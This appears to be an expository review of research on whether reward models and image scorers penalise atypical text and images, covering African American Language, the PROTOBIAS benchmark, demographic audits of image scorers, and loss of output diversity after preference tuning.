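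An effect that accounts for only 1% of the variance can matter because developers often use reward models to select extreme cases. In best-of-N sampling, a generator writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 answers scores about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. With a correlation of 0.1 between reward and a familiar style, the selected answer's style would be about 0.23 standard deviations more familiar than average, and more familiar than that of a randomly chosen answer about 57% of the time. With a correlation of 0.37, the highest in the table, the latter figure would be about 74%.

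These estimates assume that the correlation holds among answers to the same prompt, which *One Bias After Another* did not test for style. Its results for length suggest how much such a correlation can affect accuracy. With 64 answers to each math question, DeBERTa's reward had a correlation of 0.30 with length, and removing the influence of length raised the accuracy of its choices from 32.8% to 36.4%. For the other four reward models, the correlation was between −0.03 and 0.03, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

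Accuracy is a poor guide for tasks with many good answers, such as writing a poem, because style can decide which answer wins even when the winner is no worse than the others. Suppose quality accounts for 90% of the variance in reward, style for 1%, and unrelated factors for 9%. Among equally good answers, style then accounts for a tenth of the remaining variance, and its correlation with reward rises from 0.1 to about 0.32. An atypicality penalty is defined by comparing equally good answers, so a style effect that looks minor across all answers can matter much more in that comparison.

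Preference tuning can amplify such an effect. The KL term already favors wording that is probable under the reference model, and a reward model that favors common words would strengthen that preference. If the reward model and the generator also share a base model, a familiar style could raise the generator's scores even if its answers were no better. Scoring the same answers with a reward model built on a different base would help detect this.

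## Reward models and non-standard dialects

A nonstandard dialect is a better test for a penalty than spelling mistakes, because it changes a text's form without adding errors. African American Language (AAL), also known as African American English or AAVE, has its own consistent grammar. In one pattern, called zero copula, speakers leave out forms of "to be", so "She is always studying" becomes "She always studying".

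African American Language (AAL) is rare in the data that reward models learn from. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) used a classifier to score samples from public preference datasets for likeness to AAL, on a scale from 0 to 1. The training data of 13 reward models averaged 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.39 for real AAL texts. AAL is also harder for language models to predict. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared questions written in both AAL and standard English. The AAL version had higher perplexity in 96% of pairs, and its perplexity was typically 1.65 times that of the standard English version.

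If rarity alone lowered rewards, AAL should score below standard American English, which Mire and colleagues call White Mainstream English, whatever the topic.

### Responses translated by rule

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on RewardBench, which pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. They removed examples containing computer code and translated the remaining 1,843 into African American Language (AAL), using one set of rules that changes the grammar and another that respells words to reflect pronunciation.

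They first measured how often each model scored the better response higher. Every model was less accurate in AAL than in standard English, by 1 to 7 percentage points and by 4 on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For example, when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal above the answer "1234" in standard English but below it in AAL. The drop in accuracy is not evidence that the models penalize AAL, because both responses were in AAL and an equal deduction from each would not change their order.

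The direct test for a penalty compared the two versions of each response. All 17 models scored the standard English version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They also favored standard English when both responses answered the same AAL prompt, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations.

The translations themselves could explain much of this. AAL speakers judged each grammar rule correct at least 91.4% of the time, but if each change has a 95% chance of being right, a response with 20 changes has a 64% chance of containing at least one mistake. Linguistics students rated the respelling method's output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The translated responses include "ufenize" for "euthanize" and "intuprite" for "interpret". The correct answer to "Divide 45 by 9" became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", and one model gave a higher score to the wrong answer,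 22.5.

The rules also did little to make the responses resemble real AAL. The classifier's average AAL rating for the better responses rose only from 0.06 to 0.10, although the classifier was trained on tweets and may miss AAL in a chatbot's answer. At least one reward model gives lower scores to text with ordinary spelling mistakes, so strange spellings could lower the scores even if dialect itself had no effect.

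It is also unclear whether a chatbot's answer in AAL is as good as the same answer in standard English. In *VALUE* (2022), which introduced the grammar rules, speakers disagreed more about what is acceptable in a given social setting than about grammar. Annotators for *DialectLLM* (2026) said that up to 90% of dialect features, depending on the dialect, should not appear in a model's replies. If users want replies in standard English, a reward model that scores AAL replies lower is not penalizing replies of equal quality.

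### Texts written by people

Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs written by people. Most paired an AAL tweet with a crowdworker's rewrite in standard English. On these pairs, the models no longer consistently penalized AAL. Six of the same 17 models favored standard English, nine favored AAL, and two showed no significant gap. The gaps ranged from 0.34 standard deviations in favor of standard English to 0.65 in favor of AAL.

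Four of the five models without a reward layer favored AAL, and three of them had the strongest preferences for it of any model. These five are language models tuned directly on preference data. Their score, called the implicit reward, is the log ratio of a text's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the reference model. A text that is equally improbable under both models scores zero, so rarity alone does not lower the score. Of the 12 ordinary reward models, five favored AAL, five disfavored it, and two showed no significant gap.

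The human-written pairs also have problems. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, examined the tweets and found that the two versions differ in more than dialect. Crowdworkers had instructions to correct punctuation, spell out acronyms and remove emoticons. Many also removed swear words they were supposed to keep, and in more than 10% of pairs the AAL tweet contained more swearing. These changes probably favor the standard version. Clumsy rewriting has the opposite effect, as in one standard version that begins with the fragment "When you try to start issues."

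Translation quality could therefore explain why the two sets disagree. In the first set, rules produced the AAL text, which lost every time. In the second, crowdworkers produced most of the standard English text, which lost slightly more often than it won. Tweets are also unlike chatbot responses, and the reward models scored them with an empty prompt.

Language models show a more consistent pattern when they rate a writer's character traits. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that they more often gave AAL tweets low scores for positive traits and high scores for negative ones. A model can thus rate a writer less favorably because of dialect without consistently giving the text a lower reward.

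### The same answer to questions in two dialects

Yang tested ten newer reward models, none of which appeared in the earlier study. The questions came from ReDial, a collection of about 1,200 reasoning problems that Lin, Mao and colleagues built for *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024). They hired 13 AAL speakers to rewrite each problem naturally while keeping every number and condition. The writers checked one another's versions, and people who did not speak AAL checked that no essential information had changed. These translations are probably better than either set in the earlier study, although a rewritten problem may still be slightly easier or harder to follow than the original.

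Yang paired both versions of a question with the same correct answer and measured

Δr = r(standard question, answer) − r(AAL question, answer)

A positive gap means the answer scores higher when the question is in standard English. Five models had a significant positive gap, three had a significant negative gap, and two had no significant gap. Each model has its own reward scale, so the gaps are easier to compare in standard deviations of the paired differences. By that measure, they ranged from 0.42 in favor of standard English to 0.31 in favor of AAL.

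The sign of Δr also depended on the task. Averaged over the ten models, Δr was +0.43 for programming, +0.04 for math (not significant), −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning. AAL was the less predictable dialect in nearly all pairs, so rarity alone cannot explain why the sign changes.

Two reward models from the research institute Ai2 had gaps in opposite directions. The one built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of +0.41, and the one built on the instruction-tuned version had a gap of −0.19. Yang describes this as a reversal after instruction tuning, but these are two separately trained reward models, not one model before and after tuning.

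If the starting model caused the difference, it probably did not do so by making AAL more predictable than standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six instruction-tuned models on AAL tweets, each split into a beginning and a continuation. For all six, the continuation was more predictable in standard English, even when the beginning was in AAL.

Yang's test is limited evidence of a penalty because rewards matter only in comparisons between responses to the same question. If a reward model scored every answer to an AAL question 0.41 points lower, the same answer would still score highest.

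### Tokens found only in dialect texts

Yang also scored single tokens as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Some appeared only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", and others only in standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Across AAL and four other dialects, all ten models scored the dialect tokens higher on average, with a mean difference of 0.27 standard deviations.

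This is evidence against the idea that reward models score words lower simply because they are dialect. It is still consistent with common words scoring higher, because a token found only in the dialect texts need not be rare elsewhere, and "wanna" is common in many kinds of English. "Calculate" is also a poor answer to the question, and Yang did not match the tokens for frequency or meaning.

### Comparing the two studies

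The table counts the reward models with a significant gap in each direction.

| Test | Text in dialect | Favored standard English | Favored AAL | No significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues, translated by rule | Response | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Mire and colleagues, written by people | Whole text, with no prompt | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Yang, rewritten by AAL speakers | Question only | 5 | 3 | 2 |

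These results do not support the claim that reward models simply penalize rare text. The only consistent penalty appeared where the AAL text was most damaged. Yang's results do not refute the claim either, because the unusual wording was in the question and the response never changed. Rarity may still lower rewards for some models or topics.

Round-trip translation could help separate the effects of translation errors from those of dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used this method to study sentiment labels, such as positive or negative. A language model translated AAL tweets into standard English and then back into AAL. The researchers kept tweets whose label stayed the same after the round trip and whose final version sounded natural to AAL speakers. Between 82% and 95% of the disagreement in labels between dialects remained, so translation errors explained little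 of it. Neither study of reward models included such a check.

A stronger test of rarity would have AAL speakers write responses to ordinary chatbot prompts, along with standard English versions they consider equally good. If rarity matters, the reward gap between the two versions should grow with the perplexity gap.

### Accuracy for people who write in dialect

The evidence is more consistent for generators. Yang gave the ReDial problems to eight language models, and all were less accurate on the AAL versions, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 was 91.1% accurate on the standard English versions and 88.0% accurate on the AAL versions, where it made about a third more errors. Lin and colleagues found a larger gap for GPT-4o in 2024. Without step-by-step instructions, its accuracy was 83.2% in standard English and 71.6% in AAL. The two gaps are not directly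 comparable because Yang changed the format of the problems.

Yang also looked for the cause of the accuracy gap. AAL text takes slightly more tokens per word, but making the models read it one character at a time widened the gap in five of nine models and narrowed it in four. In base models, Yang compared gradients, which give the direction in which training on a text would change a model's parameters. The gradients for the AAL and standard English versions of a question had an average similarity of 0.35, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.57 for unrelated questions in standard English. A model might therefore learn less about AAL from standard text than the shared meaning would suggest, but Yang trained no models to test whether this causes the accuracy gap.

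Rarity also predicts these losses poorly. Deleting 15% of the characters from the standard questions raised their perplexity more than switching to AAL did (2.06 times versus 1.65 times). But AAL lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while no form of random damage or translation into another language lowered it by more than 1.2.

Specific grammatical patterns may matter more than rarity. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, rewrote multiple-choice questions in six dialects using rules from *Multi-VALUE* (2022). Three patterns each accounted for at least 45% of the accuracy loss on the questions where they applied: zero copula, "y'all", and "it" in place of "there", as in "it's a problem" for "there's a problem". Rarity may still contribute, since Singaporean English had both the largest increase in perplexity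 and the largest overall losses in accuracy.

Their largest figures, losses of about 20 points, exaggerate the harm because they cover only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, where accuracy can only fall. On one test, the small model Gemma 2B lost 15.6 points on such questions when they were in AAL. But its accuracy on all the rewritten questions hardly changed, going from 34.1% in standard English to 34.2% in AAL, because it also got some right that it had missed in standard English.

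Harvey and colleagues asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, questions about specific products, such as "Is this jacket machine washable?" Rufus answered incorrectly 6% of the time. When they left out "is", as AAL grammar allows, Rufus responded 69% of the time by searching for other products instead of answering.

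## Image scorers that prefer the typical picture to the correct one

With résumés and dialect texts, researchers have to show that the unusual version is as good as the usual one. The standard is clearer for images made from a description. If the description asks for two stones, a picture with three is wrong, however natural it looks.

### How a program scores an image

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the main kinds of scorer. CLIPScore uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to turn the image and the description into vectors. It then measures their similarity, much as a dense retriever compares a query with a document. VQAScore is the probability that a question-answering model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the description says.

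PickScore, ImageReward and HPS learn from human choices, like reward models for text. PickScore's data come from a web app where users picked the image they preferred. Annotators for HPS ranked images by quality and match to the description, giving quality precedence. Annotators for ImageReward rated each image's match to the description, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images overall. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor scores images without using the description.

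Developers use such scores to choose training images, compare generators, pick the best of several outputs and train generators directly. For example, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training a generator with PickScore and a second reward model trained on about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators.

Filtering can remove images before a generator learns from them. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examined which images the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor scores at 6.5 or higher, a common cutoff. Images were more likely to pass if their captions mentioned women, and more likely to fail if their captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. Rarity alone can't explain this, because pictures of men are not rare.

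### The PROTOBIAS benchmark

*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) introduces PROTOBIAS, a benchmark that tests whether scorers put typicality ahead of correctness. The paper defines prototypicality bias as a preference for typical-looking images that contradict the description.

One description asks for an animal near a pond "with exactly two bamboo stalks in the background". The correct image shows two stalks and an unusual animal, such as a cockroach. The other shows a familiar animal, such as a cat, with the wrong number of stalks. Either animal fits the description, so only the number of stalks makes the second image wrong. CLIPScore, PickScore and VQAScore all scored the wrong image higher, while people and GPT-5 chose the correct one.

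If T is the description and M the scorer, a failure occurs when

M(T, typical but wrong image) ≥ M(T, unusual but correct image)

Ties therefore count as failures.

Language models wrote three sentences for each item: the general description, a version naming the unusual animal or object, and a version naming the typical one with one detail changed, such as a number, color, position or size. Other language models checked the sentences, and three image generators drew the pictures. Two vision-language models checked each picture against the sentence used to generate it. When a person repeated this check on 900 images, their decision to keep or reject an image differed from the models' decision in 14% of cases.

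The benchmark covers three domains. The animal pairs include penguin/robin and platypus/dog. The object pairs include bean bag/chair and chopsticks/fork, though chopsticks are unusual tableware only in some countries.

The demographic domain uses stereotypes that combine religion, nationality or sexual orientation with traits such as wealth and intellect. The researchers treat a wealthy American as typical and a poor American as atypical, and reverse this for groups they classify as disadvantaged, such as Nigerians. For the description "an uneducated person", the correct image therefore shows someone from an advantaged group. These pairs test social associations, which need not reflect how common such people are in the world or in the training data.

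### Error rates of scorers and people

Six annotators judged 900 items, 300 from each domain. They saw the description and both images in random order, and chose the better match or neither. They were instructed to ignore how common, realistic or attractive an image was. The table gives the percentage of items on which each scorer, or the majority of annotators, failed to choose the correct image.

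| Evaluator | Animals | Demographic | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority) | 9% | 14% | 18% |
| CLIPScore | 75% | 72% | 68% |
| PickScore | 68% | 66% | 69% |
| HPSv2 | 75% | 62% | 62% |
| ImageReward | 48% | 52% | 38% |
| VQAScore | 49% | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 49% | 46% |

CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2 did worse than chance in every domain. A scorer may fail an item because it detects the wrong number of stalks but gives the cat a larger bonus, or because it doesn't detect the error at all. If a scorer deducts d points for the wrong detail and adds t points for a typical subject, it fails whenever t is at least as large as d. It therefore fails with d = 1 and t = 2, and also with d = 0 and t = 0.1.

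Image scorers are known to miss details. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), no reward model tested consistently scored images with visible structural flaws below flawless ones, and some often gave both the same score. But a scorer that missed the detail and had no other preference would choose at random and fail about half the time, so error rates of 62% to 75% indicate a preference for the typical image, or for something that comes with it.

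The results for ImageReward and VQAScore are harder to interpret because, with 300 items per domain, most of their error rates are statistically indistinguishable from 50%. Their scores may have depended on neither the detail nor the subject's typicality, or the effects of the two may have canceled out.

GPT-5's errors may include many ties, because it rated each image separately on a scale from 1 to 4. If it gave both images a 4, the benchmark counted that as a failure even though GPT-5 had shown no preference. It was also instructed not to reward typical images. GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, so its results may not hold for current ones.

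### Why the comparison is cleaner than most text studies

In the dialect and résumé studies, the text that scored lower may have been worse, but in PROTOBIAS the typical image is the worse match to the description because it breaks an explicit requirement. A scorer that chooses the typical image therefore ranks an unusual image below a worse one.

This reasoning applies best to CLIPScore and VQAScore, which are meant to measure how well an image matches its prompt. PickScore and HPS also predict what people like. A user who asked for an animal by a pond might prefer a cat with three bamboo stalks to a cockroach with two, and a scorer that predicted this would be working as intended. The annotators' choices don't rule this out, because they were instructed to ignore such preferences.

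It is also less certain which picture is correct than which sentence is correct. In 9% to 18% of items, most annotators did not choose the supposedly correct image. This is probably because some of those images did not show what they were meant to, or because the error in the other image was hard to see.

### Hard cases and generated images

Roy and colleagues designed the items to be difficult, so the error rates do not estimate how often these scorers fail in ordinary use. Most pairs of images that developers compare will not set an unusual correct subject against a familiar wrong one. Ideally, each item would pair the image that looks least like the description, among all those that satisfy it, with the image that looks most like it, among all those that do not. The researchers used this as a guide and did not search for the exact extremes.

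The correct image is also the unusual one in every item, so the benchmark never varies typicality and correctness separately. Adding a cat with two stalks and a cockroach with three to each item would solve this. Comparing the cat and the cockroach with two stalks each would measure the atypicality penalty directly, and comparing the two cats would show whether the scorer notices the number of stalks.

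The same design weakens the evidence for ProtoScore, a scorer that the researchers trained on other PROTOBIAS items, because a scorer could get a perfect result by always choosing the less typical image. ProtoScore chose the correct image in 95% of animal items, 91% of demographic items and 98% of object items. On objects, it beat the annotators, who scored 82%. It probably learned more than to choose the less typical image, because it also did well on Winoground, a separate test of matching images to captions that differ in small ways. There it made every match correctly in 64% of items, compared with 46% for VQAScore.

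Another limit is that every picture came from a generator. Generators were probably trained on fewer pictures of cockroaches than of cats and may draw them less well, so a scorer could be responding to how well the animal is drawn instead of which animal it is. The researchers checked image quality but acknowledge that some flaws may remain.

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) shows that tests on generated images can be misleading. Xu lightened and darkened the skin in portraits while leaving the rest of each image unchanged. On generated faces, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor clearly favored darker skin. On 210 photographs of real people, that preference disappeared, and the predictor scored both the lightened and darkened versions lower. It also penalized similar changes to the background, so it was probably responding to the editing rather than to skin tone. Xu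 did not test unusual animals or objects, but the results are a reason to repeat PROTOBIAS with photographs.

### Typicality and stereotypes in the audit of reward models

Abdel Magid and colleagues audited image scorers for demographic bias in April 2026. In one part, they scored sets of similar pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. For each scorer and description, they fitted

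score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + remainder

In the comparison by occupation, β₂ is the average score for pictures of women minus the average for pictures of men. If the description is "nurse" and pictures of women average 0.3 while pictures of men average −0.1, β₂ is 0.4. Both sets of pictures correctly show nurses, so such a gap is close to an atypicality penalty in the strict sense.

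Scorers tended to give higher scores to the gender that makes up most of an occupation's workforce in US labor statistics. On average across scorers, about 27 of the 30 descriptions with the largest gender gaps were occupations. The gaps were smaller in a dataset whose pictures showed uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because these gave the scorer better evidence of the person's job.

This is the audit's clearest finding about typicality, but typicality does not explain all of it. Scorers gave men higher scores in many occupations where most workers are women, but did not favor women in occupations where most workers are men. A general preference for pictures of men would produce that asymmetry.

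The findings on race mostly concern preferences between groups. HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest, whether the description was flattering or used a word such as "dishonest". If the scorers were matching groups to the descriptions typically associated with them, the order should have changed with the description. The scorers may still favor whichever group is most common in the training images, but the audit did not test for this.

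VQAScore, by contrast, ranked images of White people above images of Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones. This is a stereotype in the ordinary sense, because it ties good and bad traits to race.

In the other part of the audit, the researchers used scorers to change pictures. An image generator starts from random noise ε, and different noise gives a different picture for the same description p. They adjusted the noise step by step to find

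ε* = the ε that maximizes R(G(ε, p), p)

where G is the generator and R the scorer. They began with noise that produced, for instance, a Black female doctor from a description that mentioned only a doctor. After optimization with HPS, 89% of the pictures that had not initially shown a White person did so, according to an automatic classifier. The figure was 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP.

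When the researchers minimized the score instead of maximizing it, pictures of non-White people mostly still showed non-White people. The direction of the reward therefore mattered, and the shift toward the generator's usual picture of a doctor was not just the result of changing carefully chosen noise. The race classifier is a weaker part of the evidence because it relied on CLIP to compare each picture with portraits of people who had reported their own race.

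Optimization with PickScore also made pictures more sexual. The share of pictures that a classifier flagged as not safe for work rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. This is a harm to a group, but the audit contains no evidence that the sexualized pictures were more typical.

The counterfactual pictures are imperfect matched pairs. Some also differ in earrings, facial hair or background, and any of these could affect a score.

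### Typical subjects and conventional beauty

A scorer's preference for beauty can look like a preference for typicality. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested deliberately unconventional images. For each of 300 everyday scenes, they wrote a second description that asked for features such as poor lighting or clashing colors. Scorers then had to choose which image better fit the second description, one made from that description or one made from the original. A large vision-language model that agreed closely with human raters provided the correct answers.

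CLIP and BLIP, a similar model, were not trained on human preferences, and they chose correctly 91% and 97% of the time. Among the scorers that were, PickScore and HPSv2.1, both built from CLIP models, chose correctly 85% and 57% of the time, and the newer HPSv3 did so 38% of the time. Training on preferences therefore seems to have taught some scorers to give lower scores to unattractive images even when the user asks for them.

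On PROTOBIAS, by contrast, CLIPScore failed about as often as PickScore and HPSv2. CLIPScore is not trained on human preferences, so a scorer can favor typical animals and objects without preference training.

The penalty for unconventional style also applies to real photographs. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur or grain and generated a clean picture of the same content for each. HPSv3 scored the clean pictures 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, even though the description specified the effect.

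For faces, the relevant feature appears to be attractiveness. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) edited 40 facial attributes one at a time. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of the five preference models they tested. They also had a generator draw "a photo of an unattractive face", then adjusted the noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. The face's attractiveness, estimated by another model on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87, so the higher-scoring picture matched the prompt less well.

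In the same study, 47 people ranked faces and rated their attractiveness and familiarity. They tended to rank attractive faces higher, even when asked to judge only image quality, but familiarity had no significant effect. This is limited evidence against explaining the preference by familiarity alone, because half the faces were photographs of celebrities, and participants may have called a face familiar because they recognized the person, not because the face was typical.

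## Language models whose answers narrow after preference tuning

When an image scorer rates a cat above a cockroach, anyone can compare the two pictures. A generator rarely produces the answers it penalizes, so researchers have to infer the penalty from the answers it does produce, which can be strikingly alike. Zhang and colleagues show a chatbot that answered five requests for a joke about coffee with the same joke, in which the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. Three stories that had to open with "Without a goodbye" all continued with the disappearance of a woman named Elara, whose side of the bed was cold.

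Researchers use the term "mode collapse" when a generator concentrates its outputs on a few responses even though many good ones exist. It still happens in recent models. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

### Diversity at each stage of training

Developers usually turn a base model into a chatbot in stages. They first use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. Next comes preference tuning, often with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

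To see where diversity disappears, researchers have the model from each stage answer the same prompt many times. They convert each answer into a vector and calculate

diversity = 1 − average cosine similarity between pairs of answers

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0 for diversity. Zhang and colleagues measured diversity this way for poems by Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured it for versions of the smaller Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, with 16 answers per prompt. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. The table gives the percentage of the base model's diversity that remained.

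| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B, poems | 46% | 24% |
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks | 38% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks | 62% | 39% |

By the end of preference tuning, all three models had lost most of their diversity. Preference tuning roughly halved Tulu's remaining diversity but barely affected Think's, which was already low. Instruct's supervised stage started from Think's fine-tuned model and regained some of the diversity that Think had lost. Reinforcement learning then changed little, leaving Think with 38% of its diversity and Instruct with 34%. Versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average.

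Some of the lost diversity came from wrong answers. On grade-school math problems, the base model was right 56% of the time and Think was right 93% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured diversity among correct answers alone. By that measure, about 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% on a set of short programming problems.

Stories have no correct answer, so the researchers used a language model to judge their quality. It preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. But 16 stories from the base model were equivalent to 6.9 distinct stories, while 16 from the tuned models were equivalent to only about 2.6. Counting different words and phrases would have missed this narrowing. On a scale from 0 to 1, Think's variety of wording in this task rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its variety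 of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

None of these figures show which answers disappeared. A model's output could narrow to an odd answer as easily as to a common one, and narrowing to an odd answer would not be an atypicality penalty.

### How a typicality weight narrows answers

Zhang and colleagues argue that models settle on common answers because raters prefer them. Their reward formula adds a bonus for typicality, weighted by α, to a response's real usefulness:

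r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Preference tuning looks for the generator with the highest average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base model, π_ref. The best solution, π*, is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each response's base probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. DPO aims for the same solution without calculating the reward separately.

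Substituting the reward splits the factor into three:

exp(r/β) = exp(r_true/β) × exp(α log π_ref/β) × exp(ε/β)

The middle part equals π_ref to the power α/β, because exp(k log p) = p^k. The noise term, ε, is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when Z(x) rescales the probabilities. Combining the powers of π_ref gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

γ = 1 + α/β

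where ∝ means "is proportional to". If α is zero, γ is 1, and equally useful responses keep the proportions they had in the base model. If α is positive, γ exceeds 1 and probability moves toward the responses that were already common.

Suppose the base model outputs one of three equally good jokes, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With γ = 2, squaring these gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives the new probabilities.

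| Joke | Base model | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The chance that five requests all produce the same joke rises from 3% in the base model to 66% at γ = 5.

A slight preference for the familiar among raters is enough to cause this. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, γ is 5. Joke A then gets 0.4 × log(0.5/0.2) = 0.37 more reward than joke C, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters would choose A 59% of the time. But the tuned model produces joke A about 98 times as often as joke C.

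### Estimating α from human ratings

The 6,874 pairs that Zhang and colleagues matched on correctness come from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people also rated responses for overall helpfulness. To estimate α, the researchers fitted

P(first response rated more helpful) = σ(α × (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))

where ℓ is a response's average log-likelihood per token under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. In practical terms, a response one standard deviation more predictable than its rival had about a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating.

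The researchers found a similar tendency in four other sets of preference data, using five smaller base models. The preferred response was the more probable one in 52% to 62% of pairs. These pairs were not matched for correctness, so better answers may simply have been more predictable. GPT-4 rated the responses in one of the sets, UltraFeedback, so human psychology can't be the direct cause there.

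The HelpSteer pairs have a milder version of the same problem, because they match only on correctness. Suppose a one-unit rise in average log-likelihood usually comes with clearer writing that raises usefulness by 0.57 points. The regression would then give α = 0.57 even if raters did not care about typicality. Length could have a similar effect if longer answers are both more helpful and easier to predict per token. The estimate is therefore good evidence that raters favor predictable answers, but weaker evidence that predictability is the reason.

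Nor can the estimate go straight into the formula for γ. It describes the effect of the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole response. In a response of n tokens, the total is n times the average. For responses of equal length, the formula therefore becomes

γ = 1 + α/(nβ)

With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, leaving out n would give γ = 6.7. Including n gives about 1.3 for a joke of 20 tokens and 1.06 for an answer of 100 tokens. At γ = 1.3, the three jokes would have probabilities of about 0.55, 0.28 and 0.17, a modest shift rather than a collapse. Raters may care more about familiarity in jokes than in the answers in HelpSteer, but a typicality weight of this size would not by itself explain five identical jokes.

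The formula also uses one model both as the standard of typicality and as the anchor for the KL term. With the more usual anchor, a fine-tuned model π_SFT, the optimum is instead proportional to

π_SFT(y | x) × π_base(y | x)^(α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

A positive α still favors what the base model finds typical, but tuning now starts from answers that may already be narrow.

If α matters, preference tuning should make a model's writing more predictable to a base model. Nik Khah and Bahreini provide an indirect check. They had models from every training stage of two families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write short stories, then measured how surprising each token was to the other family's base model. Supervised fine-tuning reduced average surprise by 9.2% for OLMo-2 and 24.9% for Zephyr, relative to stories from their own base models. After DPO, the reductions were slightly smaller, at 7.0% and 24.0%.

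This is evidence against a large typicality effect in these models' preference tuning, although another family's base model is only a proxy for their own. Average surprise per token could also miss plots becoming more standard if the wording stayed fresh.

### Preference collapse and small differences in reward

If raters did not prefer typical text, α would be zero, and the formula would predict no narrowing among equally useful answers. A tuned model's answers could still narrow for other reasons.

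Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from the idea that a model's answers should reflect how people's preferences divide. If 60% of people would rather have tea and 40% coffee, a model suggesting a drink should say tea 60% of the time. Standard preference tuning doesn't do this, even with a perfect reward model. For two answers A and B, and with β = 1, the tuned model gives A with probability

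p_A q_A / (p_A q_A + p_B q_B)

where p is each answer's share in the reference model and q is the share of raters who prefer it. If the reference model says coffee 99% of the time, the tuned model says it with probability

(0.99 × 0.4) / (0.99 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 0.6) = 0.985

Coffee keeps about 98.5% of the probability even though most raters prefer tea. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this "preference collapse", in which the model practically ignores a preference because the reference model gave the preferred answer almost no probability.

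This calculation doesn't use the typicality weight α, so the result would be the same if α were zero. But the reference model already had this skew, and tuning slightly reduced it. Preference collapse can therefore explain why a tuned model neglects an answer that people like, but not why its answers are less diverse than the base model's.

Very uneven splits of probability between two responses may be common. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from the reference version of Llama 2 7B, one response often had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much less one-sided. They suggest that length may be responsible, because every additional token lowers a text's probability. If so, much of the imbalance comes from differences in length, and the model may not favor one response's ideas over the other's.

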